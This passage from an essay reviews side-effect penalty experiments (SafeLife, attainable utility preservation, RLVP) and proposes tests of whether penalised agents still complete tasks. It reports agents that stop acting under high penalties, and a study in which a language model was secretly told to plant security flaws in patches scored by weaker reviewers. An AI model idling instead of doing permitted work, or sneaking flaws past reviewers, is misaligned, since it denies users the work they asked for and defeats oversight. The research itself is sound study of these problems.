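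We can roughly estimate how much less work the agent would complete if the goal cells were not exempt from the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley note that penalising them too would be equivalent to lowering their reward. At a penalty of 1, each goal cell would then earn 2 points instead of 3. Earning 2 points per goal cell and losing 1 per other cell has the same ratio as 3 and 1.5, so the agent should behave about as it did at a penalty of 1.5 in the table. On the still board, that would reduce the completed work from 42% to about 26%, ignoring the point for the exit. At a penalty of 3, the agent would have nothing to gain from adding cells.

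An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the intended effect. SafeLife's navigation task requires no lasting change. The agent only has to reach the exit, through either fragile green patterns or random yellow ones that grow back. Without a penalty, it reached the exit 64.0% of the time. This fell to 6.7% at a penalty of 0.1 per cell and 3.4% at 0.2, while the damage to the green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Much of the drop in completion was probably due to the starting-state baseline, which penalised the agent for cells that changed by themselves. Wainwright and Eckersley add that their agent had no memory and easily got caught in loops.

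### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on four SafeLife tasks. Their agent had one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress views of the board into a single number. They increased the penalty weight to 0.1 during training and compared the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

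The AUP agent did best on the creation task with spawners, where it earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. On an easy creation task without spawners, it also earned slightly more reward than the ordinary agent, with 28% of the side effects. On the removal task, the two agents earned about the same reward, but AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects. On a creation task with more green cells, the AUP agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent and caused 63% of its side effects.

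These agents had to change many cells to earn their reward, so an agent that did nothing would have failed. But they could usually remove a cell they had added, and AUP penalises easily reversed changes only lightly. Removing the red cells may be irreversible, because a new cell takes its colour from the living cells around it, so a red pattern that has completely gone might never come back. AUP made the least difference to the damage in that task.

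A separate set of runs on the easy creation task shows how much depends on the weight.

| Final weight | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of its reward and caused about half the damage. At 0.5 it lost more than 60% of its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving, which gave it a perfect score for side effects. The objection predicts this inaction, but here it appeared only at weights well above the one that worked.

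The number of other goals mattered almost as much. At a weight of 0.1, the reward was 29.6 with two goals, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because in the earlier gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. A designer who adds goals to protect more of the house might therefore end up with an agent that doesn't fetch the coffee.

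Most of these agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels. When every episode used a new level, the best version of AUP still earned about as much as the ordinary agent (32.0 against 32.1), but it reduced the side-effect score only from 5.04 to 3.95.

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Turner and colleagues think this may be true of the best possible policies but not of the policies that agents learn. They suspect that the penalty sometimes helped guide agents during training. It is encouraging for designers that some agents earned more under a penalty, but this doesn't refute the coffee-fetching problem, which concerns what the penalised reward favours once an agent is good at maximising it.

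### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

All the results so far are from 2019 to 2022, and none of those agents was a language model. Newer work includes more capable agents, but their penalties mostly measure something other than impact.

Overman and Bayati come closest to testing whether penalised agents still complete their tasks. They asked a language model to write a short, a medium and a thorough patch for each of 300 real software issues. In about half the cases, they gave the model a secret instruction to include a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten weaker reviewers scored every patch. The penalty was the total difference between a patch's scores and those of the short patch, and the method adjusted the penalty's weight to keep the rate of flawed patches near a target.

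| Selection rule | Issues solved | Flawed patches chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short patch | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| No penalty | 29.0% | 55.0% |

At the 5% target, the system solved about half as many issues as it did without a penalty. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since a flawed patch can also fix the issue. The loss was limited because the baseline was a short attempt at the task, so the system still solves 12% of the issues however high the penalty weight. A coffee robot whose baseline is an idle robot can end up delivering nothing.

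Overman and Bayati also tried the method on two text adventure games that record ethical violations. In one, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same. In the other, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the agent kept 76% of its reward. How much reward an agent loses by being cautious therefore depends a lot on whether the careful options are also good moves.

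One test used ordinary AUP with a fixed weight, in a gridworld where an agent crosses a field and harms any animals in the cells it enters. In winter, when animals were scarce, the AUP agent waited for up to 33 of its 70 steps and visited 19 cells. The agent with an adjustable weight waited for at most 12 steps and visited 36 cells, but did nearly three times as much harm. Crossing a field requires no lasting change, so this result is again evidence about caution in general.

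*RLVP* (2026) penalises agents for breaking rules that a program can check. Training with the penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". The full method adds a reward for the outcome, credit for following the rules and examples of compliant behaviour, and it achieved high task success with almost no violations. This is encouraging for penalties in general, but *RLVP* penalises only particular violations, so its agents, unlike the coffee robot, are never penalised for the task's result.

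The gridworld that Tong and colleagues published in 2025 uses an AUP-style penalty, but its task is only to reach a square. The 2026 office benchmark *Task Success Is Not Enough* has the right kind of score for language-model agents, since it records both whether they met the goal and what else they changed. However, the paper compares models rather than penalties.

### A direct test

None of these experiments let the agent choose between doing a job itself and having someone else do it, so they don't test whether it would prefer buying coffee to making it. Armstrong's robot that builds a subagent is the closest case, but that is a worked example about building a machine, with no equivalent of the barista who already makes coffee for a living.

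A direct test could start with a simulated kitchen small enough for researchers to compute the best policy exactly. If the best policy fetches the coffee but a trained agent doesn't, the training is at fault, as it may have been in SafeLife's navigation task. If the best policy is to do nothing, the penalty is at fault.

The researchers would vary these things separately:

- **The size of the result.** The served coffee leads to 1, 10 or 100 later changes, while the reward and the robot's work stay the same.
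- **The route.** The robot can make coffee or buy it from a café that uses just as many beans and filters. In half the runs, the penalty covers the café's changes too.
- **The damage.** A vase stands on the shortest path to both the kitchen and the café, so a weight that is too low shows up as a broken vase.
- **The weight.** The researchers report results for every weight they try, and they also choose one weight in some houses and test it in others.

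Tests of a penalised coffee robot would need to record separately whether the owner got her coffee, whether the vase survived, who made the coffee, and everything that changed in the house and the café. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer a useful model for measuring task completion. They counted a SafeLife level as passed only if the agent filled at least half the marked squares and reached the exit within 1,000 steps, and they scored side effects separately. They also included an agent that acted at random. The coffee tests would need an idle robot for comparison as well, since it would get a perfect score on the vase without delivering any coffee.

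The competing answers predict different completion rates. Under a penalty on changed features, a robot that fetches coffee when doing so leads to 1 later change should give up when it leads to 100, unless the penalty's weight is so low that the robot breaks the vase. Under AUP, the number of later changes should matter much less, because the robot could already cause them before serving the coffee. If completion fell just as steeply under AUP, that would be strong evidence against the answer based on abilities. Comparing the two versions of the café would show how much of the preference for buying comes from leaving out other people's work.

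The same test would work with a language-model agent in a simulated office. The user might ask it to move one meeting, or all 300 meetings in a month. Both requests are harmless, but a penalty on changed records would be 300 times larger for the second. The office could also include a colleague's assistant that would do the work if the agent asked, so the researchers could count how often the agent passes the job on as the penalty's weight rises. They should also test an agent with no penalty and a plain instruction to change nothing else, because if that agent performed as well, there would be little reason to use a penalty.

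The objection would matter much less in practice if a penalty weight chosen on small requests let the agent complete large ones, prevented unauthorised changes and didn't lead the agent to hand its work to the assistant. If the agent moved the single meeting but didn't move the 300, the objection would apply to office software as well as to fetching coffee.
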